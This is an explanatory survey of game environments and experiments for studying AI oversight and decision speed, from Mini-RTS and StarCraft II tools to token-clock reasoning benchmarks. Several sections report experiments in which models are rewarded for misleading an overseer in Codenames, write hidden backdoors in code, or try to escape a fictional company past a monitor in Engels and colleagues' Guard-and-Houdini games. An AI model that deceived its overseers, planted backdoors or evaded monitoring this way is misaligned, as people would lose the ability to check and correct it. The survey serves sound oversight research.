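Tian, Gong and colleagues (2017), in *ELF*, decided against adapting any existing strategy game. In their view, commercial games such as StarCraft are realistic but closed, hard to customise and expensive to run. They also looked at open-source strategy games, including Spring and OpenRA, and found that most of these concentrated on graphics and network play, did not aim to run faster than real time, and had no simple connection to machine-learning software. So they wrote their own engine and a small game for it, Mini-RTS, which has resource gathering, troop building, combat and an unexplored map. They compared it with the alternatives as follows:

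| Engine | Realism | Code available | Computing needs | Learning algorithms included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft I and II | High | No | High | No |
| TorchCraft | High | Yes | High | No |
| ORTS, BattleCode | Medium | Yes | Low | No |
| microRTS, MazeBase | Low | Yes | Low | No |
| Mini-RTS | Medium | Yes | Low | Yes |

The realism ratings are Tian and colleagues' own judgement, but speed is easier to measure. Mini-RTS runs at 40,000 frames a second on one core of a laptop, compared with about 7,000 for ViZDoom, 6,000 for an Atari emulator, 2,000 for TorchCraft and 120 for Malmo, the platform built on Minecraft. The comparison somewhat favours Mini-RTS, because it passes its data straight to the learning program and draws no picture. A human overseer would need a picture, which Mini-RTS can display in a web browser. Its speed allowed Tian and colleagues to train an agent for the full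 game in one day with six processors and one graphics card.

The engine runs many games at once, for example 1,024, and pauses each game that needs a decision until the decision arrives. One game can also send its state to several models. Tian and colleagues intended this for planning and for agents that play against themselves, but a researcher could use the same connection to show every decision to an overseer model.

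Control over the clock also made it easy to test different action ratios, which Leong could not do in StarCraft II. The trained agent chose one of nine broad orders every 50 ticks of the game clock. Its scripted opponents decided every 50, 20 or 10 ticks. One of them built five tanks and attacked, and the other harassed the agent with quick raids. The win rates come from 10,000 games:

| Opponent's decisions for each of the agent's | Agent's wins against the tank attack | Agent's wins against the raids |
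|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.4% | 63.6% |
| 2.5 | 61.4% | 55.4% |
| 5 | 52.8% | 51.1% |

The agent's lead over the tank attack shrank from about 134 Elo points to about 20. The agent lost strength gradually, and it still won slightly more than half of its games against opponents that decided five times as often. But a scripted opponent gains only quicker reactions from its extra decisions. An opponent that could also use them to make better plans would probably gain more.

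### Engines for language models

Mini-RTS supplies its data to neural networks as numbers, which are of little use to a language model. *TowerMind* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, AAAI 2026) criticizes light strategy games in general for this. The environments that do give language models text run on StarCraft II, which the paper says takes about 30 GB of disk space, 2 GB of memory and a dedicated graphics card. The graphics card is not always necessary, since the Linux build of StarCraft II can draw in software, but the disk space is harder to avoid.

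TowerMind is a tower defence game, in which the player builds towers beside a road to stop waves of enemies. It needs 0.15 GB of disk space and no graphics card. The model can receive the situation as text, a picture or a list of numbers, and researchers can design new levels in a graphical editor. The waves are fixed in advance, so an unpredictable opponent does not add noise to the results.

Wang and colleagues compared seven models with five human experts on TowerMind. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model far behind today's best, had the highest average score, at 42% of the experts' level. Some levels contain building sites so far from the road that a tower there can never hit anything, and the models kept building on them. An overseer could recognise this error at a glance, which would make TowerMind convenient for a first test of whether a veto works, but less suitable for testing whether a weak overseer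 can catch a subtle mistake.

Li and colleagues had nearly the opposite complaint about TextStarCraft II, the environment Leong used. They thought it simplified the game too much, because the model could not control individual units or choose where to place buildings. Their LLM-PySC2 environment restores these choices by letting an agent name a unit and a position on the screen. Its agents can also use images as well as text and send each other messages.

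The extra control made the game much harder for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. With simplified orders, it won 42% of its games against the built-in opponent at level 5. At level 2, it won 50% when it had to direct units in combat and 17% when it had to choose building sites. It won no games at level 3 in either case. Each setting had only twelve games, but differences this large are unlikely to be chance. Researchers who want to supervise a capable agent may have to accept simplified orders or use a much stronger model.

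LLM-PySC2 queries all its agents at the same time and delays the next step until they have replied or a maximum waiting time has passed. If a query keeps failing, the agent takes a default action. This is a sensible precaution against a lost connection, but an experimenter who adds a human overseer would have to raise the maximum waiting time, or the game might move on while the overseer is still reading.

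*RTSGAMEBENCH* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) uses Beyond All Reason, an open-source game whose engine descends from Spring, instead of StarCraft II. Beyond All Reason has 554 kinds of units and buildings, compared with 96 in StarCraft II, and its maps can be 64 times as large. Kim and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for testing few combinations of allies and enemies, reporting only a final result that doesn't show what skill was lacking, and offering a fixed set of scenarios. They added team games, games with several rival players, and short scenarios that each emphasise one skill, such as defending several places at once. A group of language-model agents can write more scenarios on request.

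The game runs for a fixed interval between decisions and pauses while the model generates its reply. A slow reply does not put the agent at a disadvantage, so the benchmark cannot measure time pressure as it stands. But an experimenter could lengthen the interval to slow the agent by an exact amount.

Kim and colleagues also found a way for an agent to cope with long intervals. Their agent gives each group of units a plan with conditions, so that one command follows another when the group's situation changes. Certain emergencies trigger an early call to the model. The StarCraft agent that Leong slowed lacked these features and might have lost fewer games with them. Such a plan also shows an overseer the agent's intentions in advance, although a plan with several branches takes longer to check than a single order.

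### Where the costs fall

Every route takes a lot of engineering time. Mathieu and colleagues call building a good StarCraft II agent "a massive engineering endeavor", even though they could build on the official interface and several years of earlier work. For LLM-PySC2, Li and colleagues had to translate more than a hundred written orders into sequences of camera movements, selections and clicks. Researchers who write a new game avoid this translation, but they have to invent the units, rules and opponents.

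The amount of computation needed depends on how many games the experiment runs. Tian and colleagues note that TorchCraft needs a separate container, a sealed-off software system, for every copy of StarCraft. Mathieu and colleagues reduced computation by training only on recorded games, and to reduce it further they tested their agents during training against a single built-in opponent. Computation matters a great deal for an AI overseer that has to judge thousands of matches, but much less for a human overseer, since one copy of StarCraft II can easily keep up with a person who needs ten seconds per decision.

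Missing logs take a lot of work to replace. A StarCraft II replay is little more than a list of the players' inputs, so a researcher has to run the whole match again to find out what was on the map. Even then, some actions do not match the original exactly, because the interface records clicks and selections differently from the game. For *STARDATA*, Lin, Gehring and colleagues (2017) ran 65,646 Brood War replays through TorchCraft and recorded the full state of the game every three frames. The resulting dataset contains 496 million player actions.

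StarCraft II has little randomness, and most of it is cosmetic. The game varies the time between a soldier's shots so that a group does not fire in unison. It also shuffles the order in which units act, so if two players attack in the same update, whose damage lands first is random. In a close fight, that order can affect who survives, and a researcher comparing two overseers could mistake the result for a difference in their judgement. Fixing the seed removes this problem in stepped mode, but it does not remove the timing differences of real-time play.

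Dependence on the vendor is the problem that researchers can do least about. PySC2 requires the full commercial game, and a replay runs correctly only on the version that produced it. About 20 million recorded games are public, but Mathieu and colleagues used only a narrow range of versions for technical reasons, which left nearly 5 million. *Headless Linux version broken on "develop" branch* (jaens, June 2019) reported that a Python library no longer worked on Linux because its programmers had adapted it to the newest version of the game, while the Linux build was still at an older one. *s2client-api* (2017), Blizzard's own C++ library for the interface, had 110 open issues in January 2025 and had not been updated since December 2019. With Doom or Beyond All Reason, researchers can at least repair the code themselves.

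### What a commercial game offers in return

The main attraction of commercial games is their depth. Mathieu and colleagues estimate that a StarCraft II player has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, compared with 18 in an Atari game. Vinyals and colleagues add that somebody else designed the game to be hard for people, so researchers cannot adjust the task, even unconsciously, to suit their own methods. An oversight experiment needs some of this difficulty, because in a very simple game the overseer can see every mistake, and researchers won't learn much about supervising an agent that plays better than its overseer.

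The ten levels of built-in opponent take little compute to run and play consistently enough for comparisons. The three strongest levels cheat by getting extra resources or seeing more of the map. All ten follow fixed rules that a good player can learn to exploit, so an agent may beat them with a trick that would fail against a person.

Millions of people already know the game, which is hard to reproduce with a new one. Its official ranking runs from roughly 0 to 7,000 points, and a player with more than 3,500 is in the top 22%. A researcher could recruit overseers at 2,500, 3,500 and 4,500 points, have them supervise an agent that plays at 5,000, and measure how large the skill gap can become before they stop catching its mistakes. Tian and colleagues could report only that one human player of Mini-RTS beat the tank attack in 90% of games and the raids in 50%. Anyone using Mini-RTS to study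 human oversight would have to train the overseers first and then find a way to rate them.

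## Small games built for measuring speed and oversight

Some researchers have studied oversight in games much smaller and simpler than commercial ones. Most are turn-based, so pausing doesn't affect play, and one computer can play thousands of games. But researchers can't use a turn-based game to study what happens when an overseer answers too late. The commenter who criticised Leong's StarCraft experiment proposed keeping the games small and adding a clock, so that agents could learn to play at many different speeds.

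### An agent that can ask for help

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, studied an agent that can hand a decision to a human. At each step, the agent's original program proposes an action, and an added policy chooses whether to go ahead ("play") or defer to the human ("ask"). At the same time, the human chooses "trust" or "oversee". If the agent asks and the human oversees, the human can change the action or shut the agent down. Otherwise the proposed action goes ahead, so the human cannot veto an agent that does not ask. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent situations in which forcing an intervention is impractical or impossible.

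Overman and Bayati ran their first test in Lavaland, a grid of 10 by 12 squares. The agent learned an efficient route to a goal along dirt paths. They then put lava across the paths in three places without retraining the agent. The simulated human can recognise a dangerous move but doesn't know the way to the goal, so each correction is a random safe move. Both players lose 50 points if the agent enters lava, 0.1 if it asks, 0.1 if the human oversees, and 0.05 for every step. A correction therefore takes 0.2 points from each player, which is worthwhile if the risk of entering lava is above about 0.4%.

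The "human" here is a policy that learned alongside the agent's policy. Within 2,500 rounds of training, the violation rate fell from about 15% to zero. The two players asked and oversaw about half the time at first and 28.2% of the time by the end, mostly near the lava.

Overman and Bayati also proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that gains by asking less cannot harm the human. They assume that the expected rewards of the two players have the form

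V(agent) = Φ + U(agent), V(human) = Φ + U(human)

Here Φ is a shared part, U(agent) depends only on the human's policy, and U(human) depends only on the agent's policy. Suppose the agent gains by switching from asking to playing in one situation. The human's policy has not changed, so U(agent) has not changed either, and the whole gain must come from Φ. The human receives the same gain in Φ, plus any change in U(human). Overman and Bayati assume that U(human) does not fall when the agent asks less, so the human cannot lose from the switch.

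In Lavaland these assumptions hold because both players receive the same reward, which makes the conclusion almost automatic. A weaker guarantee covers players whose rewards differ. If each player has a private reward of at most κ per step, the human can lose no more than 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for future rewards. With Lavaland's γ of 0.99, a private reward of 0.1 per step allows a loss of up to 40 points, nearly as bad as walking into lava, so the guarantee is of little use for an agent with goals of its own.

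In a second test, two 30-billion-parameter language models played an agent and its human overseer in simulated office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. At risky steps, the agent asked 99.4% of the time and the overseer looked 99.8% of the time. At safe steps, the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%. But the rules made every risky step safe if the agent asked and the overseer looked, so the overseer had to learn when to look but never had to judge what it saw.

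Both tests apply a fixed penalty for overseeing, and the agent stands still until the correction arrives. An experimenter could add time pressure to Lavaland by letting the agent take three more steps before each correction takes effect. The agent would then have to ask for help at least three squares before the lava, so the share of steps with an intervention would probably rise above 28.2%.

### Overseers with known flaws

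An experiment with the party game Codenames used simulated overseers that could make mistakes. The language model Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, receives six good words and four bad ones and gives a one-word clue. A fixed program then guesses the words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops at the first bad one. The true score is the number of good words the program guesses.

During training, the model's reward comes from an overseer that estimates this score by comparing words two at a time. A flawless overseer always gets the score right. A lazy one skips two of the good words, so its scores tend to be too low. A negligent one skips two of the bad words, so its scores are too high. A biased one halves the similarity of two bad words to the clue, which has much the same effect.

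The experimenters compared three ways of organising the oversight. In the first, the overseer works alone. In the second, the model lists the words its clue is meant to pick out, and the overseer checks whether a bad word would come first. In the third, another model names bad words that it expects the program to guess too early, and the overseer checks only those claims. The experimenters also repeated the training with a bonus for misleading the overseer. With the negligent overseer, the results were:

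| Method | True score | True score with bonus | Overseer's accuracy | Accuracy with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer alone | 2.78 | 1.73 | 43% | 25% |
| Model lists its targets | 2.70 | 2.35 | 71% | 67% |
| Second model adds critiques | 2.95 | 2.87 | 91% | 91% |

With the bonus, the overseer working alone believed the average score was 4.00 when it was 1.73. Critiques almost eliminated the damage from negligence, because the overseer no longer had to search for bad words. They did not correct bias, since a biased overseer misjudges a bad word even after someone points it out.

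Critique is more reliable in this game than in most real tasks. The score depends on the bad word closest to the clue, so the strongest possible objection is always true. A critic of a long legal document could raise a convincing objection to a correct passage, and an overseer might accept it.

The experimenters fixed every source of randomness, so when a method fully covered a flaw, training with the flawed overseer matched training with the flawless one exactly. They confirmed the match over the first few steps and then stopped the duplicate runs, which saved a lot of computing.

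The experiment has no clock, but it counts the overseer's comparisons. A flawless overseer needed 8.96 comparisons per clue when working alone, 4.52 with a list of targets and 2.25 with critiques. If a person took two seconds per comparison, these would take about 18, 9 and 4.5 seconds. The simulated overseers skip the same number of words however much time they have, while a real one would probably skip more when hurried. An experimenter could imitate time pressure by giving the overseer a budget of comparisons and reducing it step by step.

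### Four games between a Guard and a Houdini

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the overseer and the overseen model become more capable. They call the overseer the Guard and the model that tries to escape oversight the Houdini. Each of up to 14 language models played both roles and received a separate Elo rating for each. In the Elo system, the difference between two ratings gives the chance of winning:

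p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Here p is the Guard's chance of winning, G is its rating, and H is the Houdini's rating. Equal ratings give 50%, and a Guard 400 points behind wins one game in eleven.

Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general ability, for which they used its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models:

| Game | The Guard's task | Who improves with general ability |
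|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As five villagers, identify one secret killer | Both, the Guard faster |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | The Guard |
| Backdoor Code | Notice hidden harmful behaviour in a program | Both, the Houdini faster |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | The Guard |

The result for Backdoor Code looks worrying because stronger Houdinis were better at writing backdoors that worked. They were no better at hiding them, since the Guard was as likely to notice a working backdoor from a strong model as one from a weak model.

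Engels and colleagues also calculated whether a chain of overseers would help. In the chain, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose the first Guard is 500 points behind the final Houdini in general ability and 300 behind in the game, and that each point of general ability adds one point in either role. A single step succeeds 15% of the time. With two steps, each succeeds 43% of the time and both succeed 18% of the time. With three, the whole chain succeeds 16% of the time, so two steps are best.

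With the best number of steps and a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated success rate is 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The Debate figure is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. All four figures are extrapolated, since the models in the study span only 274 points.

The rules of each game fix how much each side can do. In Wargames, the AI and its monitor each submit five actions per simulated month, an action ratio of 1:1. In Backdoor Code, the Guard can take as long as it likes to read the program, so a fast Houdini has no advantage over a slow Guard. The ratio in Wargames would be easy to change by giving the AI ten actions a month and leaving the monitor with five.

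### Hex as a model for a study of speed

A critic commenting on *AI Alignment via Slow Substrates*, Leong's account of the StarCraft experiment, suggested using a large tic-tac-toe board or a continuous version of Pong. Either game would be simple enough that researchers could train one agent from scratch at many action ratios with a few graphics cards.

The game must not be too simple, though. Engels and colleagues also tried a counting game in which players take one to four tokens from a pile of 21 and whoever takes the last one wins. Stronger language models wrote better programs for it until they found the perfect strategy, after which extra ability made no difference. Extra speed might soon stop helping in such a game too.

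The critic's model for the study was Jones (2021), *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, which had no overseer and no clock. To find out whether small, cheap experiments can predict the results of large ones, Jones used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The rules are short, and a bigger board makes the game harder without changing them.

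The agents learned through AlphaZero, an algorithm that trains a neural network by having it play itself. The network suggests moves, a search through possible continuations improves on them, and the network learns to imitate the improved play. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots of them during training. Each pair of snapshots played 1,024 games. An existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones set its rating to zero and measured how far below it each agent was.

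For the best agent at each level of compute, the ratings closely follow a simple formula:

Elo = 510 · log₁₀(C) − 430 · b − 4,400

Here C is the training compute in arithmetic operations and b is the board's side length. The formula applies between random play and perfect play, where the curve becomes flat. Ten times as much compute adds about 500 points, and an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins roughly two games in three. Increasing b by one multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Setting the rating to zero gives about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ operations for an 8×8 board and 1.6 × 10¹⁶ for 9×9.

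Results on small boards predicted results on large ones well, and the error shrank quickly as Jones added more board sizes to the fit. A study of speed could use the same check by fitting a curve to results at ratios up to 8:1, predicting the result at 16:1, and then playing games at that ratio to test the prediction. Similar curves may well appear in other games, since Neumann and Gros found them in Connect Four and Pentago (*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, 2024).

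Jones also measured how training can replace thinking during play. Agents think longer by searching more positions before each move, from 1 to 512 in these experiments. On the 9×9 board, ten times as much training compute let an agent play equally well with about a fifteenth of the playing compute. Playing compute can't be reduced further this way once the search is down to a single position.

More training could make up for a limit on an AI's thinking time, which matters for any plan to control an AI with such a limit. But players in Hex alternate moves, so an agent always gets its turn, however little it thinks. In a real-time game, an agent can also lose its chance to act, and Jones's exchange rate between training and thinking time doesn't cover that loss.

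### Drawing a curve of strength against speed

To put action ratios on such a graph, an experimenter has to turn wins and losses into points. Rearranging the Elo formula gives

lead = 400 · log₁₀(wins / losses)

A player who wins three games for each loss has an Elo lead of 400 · log₁₀(3), or about 191 points. The critic casually gave 500 points as an example for that record, but a 500-point lead requires almost 18 wins per loss.

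Suppose two copies of the same Pong agent play each other, and both know the ratio of their decision rates (the action ratio). The slower copy always makes 10 decisions a second, and the faster one makes 10, 15, 20, 40 or 80, for ratios of 1:1, 3:2, 2:1, 4:1 and 8:1. The experimenter converts the faster copy's results at each ratio into a lead and plots the lead against the logarithm of the ratio, so each doubling of speed takes up the same width. The curve starts at a lead of zero because equally fast copies should win equally often.

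If the faster copy won 75% of its games at 2:1, the second point on the curve would be at 191. If the curve were a straight line, the faster copy would lead by 112 points at 3:2 and win 66% of its games. A curve that flattened out would mean further speed helped little. A sudden rise might indicate events that only a player above a certain speed can influence, as the critic expected.

At a 75% win rate, the 95% margin of error is about 25 Elo points either way with 1,000 games, but it would be about 250 with ten games, as in Leong's experiment. Extreme speed ratios are also hard to measure directly, because a player 2,000 points behind, the gap between random and perfect play on a 9×9 Hex board, should win only about once in 100,000 games. Comparing each pace with the next one up and adding the differences is easier.

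Adding rating differences only works if the ratings are consistent. In rock-paper-scissors, each choice beats one of the other two and loses to the other, so a rating is meaningless. Something similar could happen in Pong if a slow, defensive style beat a fast one but lost to a medium one. Jones tested for this by also having every agent play a single top agent. The results were noisier but had the same pattern. A study of speed should include a similar test.

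The ratio between the two players' decision rates doesn't determine the result by itself. In Pong, making twenty decisions a second against an opponent's ten may hardly matter, but making two against one could decide most points, even though the ratio is the same. The experimenter would need several curves, each with a different pace for the slower player.

These curves would help show how much a developer would have to slow a better agent to cancel its advantage, which Leong's experiment could not show. Suppose ten times the training compute added 500 points in Pong, as it does in Hex, and each halving of speed removed 100 points. The developer would have to halve the agent's speed five times, making it 32 times slower. In a game where each halving removed only 25 points, canceling the same advantage would take 20 halvings, making the agent about a million times slower, and slowing it would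 be useless as a safeguard.

Two Pong players of different speeds are still opponents, and neither oversees the other. An experimenter could study oversight by adding a third policy that watches one player and can freeze its paddle, and by rewarding that player for occasionally breaking a rule.

### What continuous time and continuous actions add

In a turn-based game, a 3:2 ratio of moves requires a repeating order, such as A, A, A, B, B or A, A, B, A, B. Three moves in a row can be much more dangerous than two, so the result depends on an arbitrary choice of order. In continuous time, the ball keeps moving and each player decides at its own regular interval. If A decides every 100 milliseconds and B every 150, the ratio is 3:2 and the experimenter doesn't have to choose an order. The experimenter can set any other ratio by changing one interval.

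Continuous actions also keep losses caused by coarse controls from being mistaken for losses caused by slow reactions. Suppose a paddle can only stand still or move at 60 centimetres a second, and its player decides every half second. Every movement is then 30 centimetres long, so the player often overshoots even when it knows exactly where the ball will land. If the player can choose any speed up to that limit, it can cover 17 centimetres in half a second by moving at 34 centimetres a second, and its remaining losses come from reacting late.

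A computer still has to divide the game into small steps, so "continuous" here means the steps are short enough not to matter. Very short steps cause problems for standard learning methods.

### Why Q-learning fails when the steps are short

Many game-playing agents use Q-learning, which estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action a in state s. This value is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its usual policy afterwards. The agent picks the action with the highest value. V(s) is the total reward it can expect if its usual policy chooses the current action too.

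Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, proved that these two values become equal as the time step shrinks. Let h be the length of a step, r(s, a) the reward per second, and F(s, a) the speed and direction in which the state changes under action a. If the agent holds the action for one step, the new state is about s + F(s, a) · h, and

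Q(s, a) = h · r(s, a) + γʰ · V(new state)

where γ is the discount per second. For a short step, the value of the new state is close to V(s) + h · ∇V(s) · F(s, a), where ∇V describes how the value changes as the state changes. The discount γʰ is close to 1 + h · ln γ. Putting these together gives

Q(s, a) ≈ V(s) + h · [r(s, a) + ∇V(s) · F(s, a) + ln γ · V(s)]

The action appears only in the bracketed term, which is multiplied by h. As h approaches zero, the value of every action approaches V(s), and the agent loses its basis for choosing between them.

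Suppose a Pong player loses 0.2 points for each second it moves the paddle the wrong way. The values of the right and wrong moves then differ by 0.1 with half-second steps, but by only 0.002 with 10-millisecond steps. If the neural network's estimates are typically wrong by 0.01, it will usually choose correctly with the longer steps but do little better than guess with the shorter ones. The faster player would lose points because of its learning method, and the experimenter might mistakenly conclude that speed is a disadvantage.

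Short steps also make exploration harder. Agents often learn by taking occasional random actions. At 100 decisions a second, random movements up and down cancel out within a fraction of a second, so the paddle jitters in place and the agent discovers nothing new.

The discount causes another problem. An agent that multiplies future rewards by 0.99 at each step looks about 100 steps ahead, which is ten seconds at ten decisions a second but only one second at 100. The fast player would therefore plan over a shorter time, again for reasons unrelated to speed itself.

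### The remedy and later work

The remedy is to learn the difference between actions directly, at a scale that doesn't shrink. Leemon Baird suggested this in 1994, and Tallec and colleagues adapted it to modern neural networks as Deep Advantage Updating. They define the advantage of an action as

A(s, a) = [Q(s, a) − V(s)] / h

In the Pong example, the advantages of the right and wrong moves differ by 0.2 at any step length h. One network learns V and another learns the advantage A, with Q = V + h · A. This split is ambiguous, because adding an amount to V and subtracting the matching amount from A leaves Q unchanged. Tallec and colleagues therefore require the agent's preferred action to have an advantage of exactly zero. They enforce this by subtracting the advantage network's output for the preferred action from its output for every action.

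They also changed three other parts of the method. The discount stays constant per second instead of per step. The random noise used for exploration changes gradually, so an agent keeps trying the same direction long enough for it to have an effect. The learning rate shrinks in proportion to h. If it shrank faster, the network would stop learning as h approached zero, and if it shrank more slowly, the network's parameters could grow without bound.

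Tallec and colleagues compared their method with DDPG, a relative of Q-learning for continuous actions, on simulated control tasks using time steps of several lengths. Their method performed reasonably at every length when balancing a pendulum and controlling two walking robots, Bipedal Walker and Ant. DDPG got worse with shorter time steps on Ant and on Half-Cheetah, a running robot, and became erratic on the pendulum. The new method was not clearly stable on Half-Cheetah either, and results on Cartpole, another balancing task, were too noisy to interpret. Each average comes from five runs, and none of the tasks had an opponent or an overseer.

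The likely explanation for Half-Cheetah is also relevant to Pong. The proof assumes that the value changes smoothly with the state, but in Half-Cheetah the value may jump between quite different habits, such as moving on the head or on the back. In Pong, the value jumps when the ball is just within the paddle's reach, because a moment's delay can then lose the point.

Later researchers have mostly extended the theory. *q-Learning in Continuous Time* (2022), by Jia and Zhou, treats the limit of the advantage as a separate function, the "little q-function", and covers environments with continuous random disturbances. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the same rescaling to agents that predict the range of possible rewards instead of the average. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes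 a subtler error, in which the total reward an agent maximises in discrete steps differs from the total in continuous time.

Proofs that Q-learning converges usually rely on a discount below 1 at each step, but this discount approaches 1 as the steps shrink. *PhiBE-Q-Learning* (2026) gives guarantees that still hold in that case, for systems that change smoothly apart from random disturbances. *A Model-Free Continuous-Time RL Algorithm from Discrete-Time Off-Policy Data* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the method to learn one function instead of two. The agent learns off-policy, which means from records of actions it may not have chosen itself.

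Yao and colleagues also found that shorter steps do not always produce a better agent. Shorter steps approximate continuous time more accurately, but each contains more noise relative to what the agent needs to learn. If random disturbances affect the system, a step one hundredth as long contains a hundredth of the action's effect but a tenth of the typical disturbance. If the number of recorded steps is fixed, the estimates eventually get worse as the steps get shorter.

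The critic's request to share training fairly between speeds is complicated because training can be matched by decisions or by hours of play. If a player at 100 decisions a second and one at ten both train for a million decisions, the fast player plays less than three hours of Pong and the slow one almost 28. If both train for the same number of hours, the fast player makes ten times as many decisions and uses far more compute. The experimenter should probably report both comparisons, since a lead that appears in only one may come from the amount of training.

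A study of moderate ratios could avoid most of these difficulties. A game that updates 120 times a second could let one player decide every 12 updates and the other every 18, which gives a 3:2 ratio without very short steps. The difficulties return at a ratio like 100:1, where if the slow player decides once a second, its opponent must decide 100 times a second. Using a different learning method might also help. Tallec and colleagues note that some algorithms that learn only from their current behaviour, such as PPO, may be unaffected by step length if researchers set them up correctly, but the team did not test any of these algorithms.

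It is unclear whether anyone has run the continuous Pong study, but other experiments cover parts of it. Kempka and colleagues trained Doom agents at fifteen paces, but against a monster that stood still. Tian and colleagues varied the pace of the opponents in Mini-RTS, but those opponents followed fixed scripts. Researchers have since trained language models under time pressure in simulations more complicated than Pong. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since Jones's whole Hex study took only about 600 hours of computing on gaming graphics cards.

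## Simulations that charge the agent for thinking time

TextStarCraft II could pause for a slow language model, but pausing would have removed the delay that Leong wanted to study. With a simulated clock, the researcher can pause the program at any time and keep the delay, because the environment's clock advances according to how much the agent has thought. Researchers have built several such simulations for language models since 2025. They all measure agents, and none has an overseer who can approve or block an action.

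### How the clock works

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The simplest clock counts these tokens. Suppose the world moves one step for every 8,000 tokens, and an agent writes 20,000 before it decides what to do. At 8,000 tokens and again at 16,000, the agent has not decided, so the program applies a default action, such as continuing in the same direction, and the world moves. The decision is ready at 20,000 and takes effect at 24,000, when the world has moved two steps since the agent looked at it.

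The ordinary synchronous loop and the real-time loop differ in only two places:

| Stage | Synchronous loop | Real-time loop |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | The agent receives the current state | The agent receives the current state |
| Think | The agent thinks for as long as it needs | The agent thinks until the step's token allowance runs out |
| Act | The program waits for the decision | The program uses the decision if it is ready, and the default action if not |
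| Update | The world moves one step | The world moves one step |

If the allowance is large enough, the agent always finishes in time and the real-time loop behaves like the synchronous one. A researcher can therefore vary the time pressure from none to severe by changing only the allowance.

The real-time loop does not depend on wall-clock time. The researcher can pause the program while the agent is reasoning and resume it the next day, as long as the saved state includes the unfinished text. A slow computer does not put the agent at a disadvantage either. This was also true of the games that DeepMind's StarCraft agents played, but those agents used no game time when they were thinking.

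### Three games at four speeds

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a set of three small games in which time is measured by the tokens the agent generates. In Freeway, the agent crosses eight lanes of traffic and returns to the start if a car hits it. In Snake, it steers a growing snake towards apples that disappear after a while, and the game ends if the snake hits a wall, an obstacle or itself. In Overcooked, it makes and serves soup with a scripted partner. The default action is to keep moving in the same direction in Freeway and Snake, and to stand still in Overcooked. Each game lasts at most 100 steps, and scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best result any agent achieved.

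The planning agent uses DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. It works out several moves in advance and carries them out before it thinks again. At medium difficulty, it scored as follows:

| Tokens per step | Freeway | Snake | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| 16,000 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 8,000 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 4,000 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Its average fell from 0.92 at the slowest pace to 0.05 at the fastest. The default action may explain some of the difference between games at 16,000 tokens. A cook who stands still for a step loses a little time, but a snake that keeps going straight may hit a wall.

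The agent's reasoning was often good but out of date. In one game of Snake, it correctly worked out that eating the nearest apple would lead to a collision later. But the snake had moved while the agent was thinking, so the plan steered it into a wall.

A reactive agent using DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning, chose one action at every step. It always finished in time, so it scored 0.39 at all four speeds. The planning agent did much better at 32,000 tokens and much worse at 8,000, so a researcher who tested only one speed could have concluded that either agent was better. R1 cut off at 4,000 tokens scored about 0.01, because it usually had not chosen an action by then.

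Wen and colleagues got better results by running both models at once, in a system they call AgileThinker. R1 plans continuously, and in the last part of each step V3 picks an action based on the current state and R1's unfinished reasoning. The average score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58 as the pressure rose.

AgileThinker had an advantage because its two models ran in parallel and could write more tokens per step than a single agent. Wen and colleagues therefore also tested the two models taking turns within one allowance. Taking turns, they scored 0.72 in Freeway, 0.58 in Snake and 0.85 in Overcooked, compared with 0.84, 0.54 and 0.92 in parallel, so the benefit came mostly from dividing the work.

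This arrangement could be adapted for oversight. The second model would read the first one's unfinished plan and, at the end of each step, could veto the next move instead of choosing it. The results suggest that the amount of time it gets would matter. With 8,000-token steps, AgileThinker did best when V3 had about 2,000 tokens in Snake and Overcooked and about 5,000 in Freeway. With only 500, V3 could not use the plan properly. An overseer with too little time might fail in the same way, even if its judgement were good.

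### From tokens to seconds

A token clock is only useful for studying real-time behaviour if tokens correspond to time. Wen and colleagues checked this by recording how long their games took through DeepSeek's public service. They fitted a straight line,

T = 0.0473 · N + 334.55

where T is the running time in seconds and N is the number of tokens the models wrote. The fit has an R² of 0.9986, where 1 would mean that the token count predicts the time perfectly.

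They also ran the games against a real clock, with one step every six minutes, or roughly 8,000 tokens. The planning agent scored 0.12 in Freeway, 0.04 in Snake and 0 in Overcooked, while AgileThinker scored 0.88, 0.45 and 0.89. Results with the token clock were similar at this speed.

The clock can closely match total running times and still be inaccurate at individual steps, though. A reply that takes a minute longer than usual hardly changes the total for a run of several hours, but it could easily make the snake turn too late to avoid the wall. The token count also leaves out the fixed 335 seconds, which comes to about three seconds a step over 100 steps. That matters little when a step lasts six minutes but would matter a lot when a step lasts five seconds.

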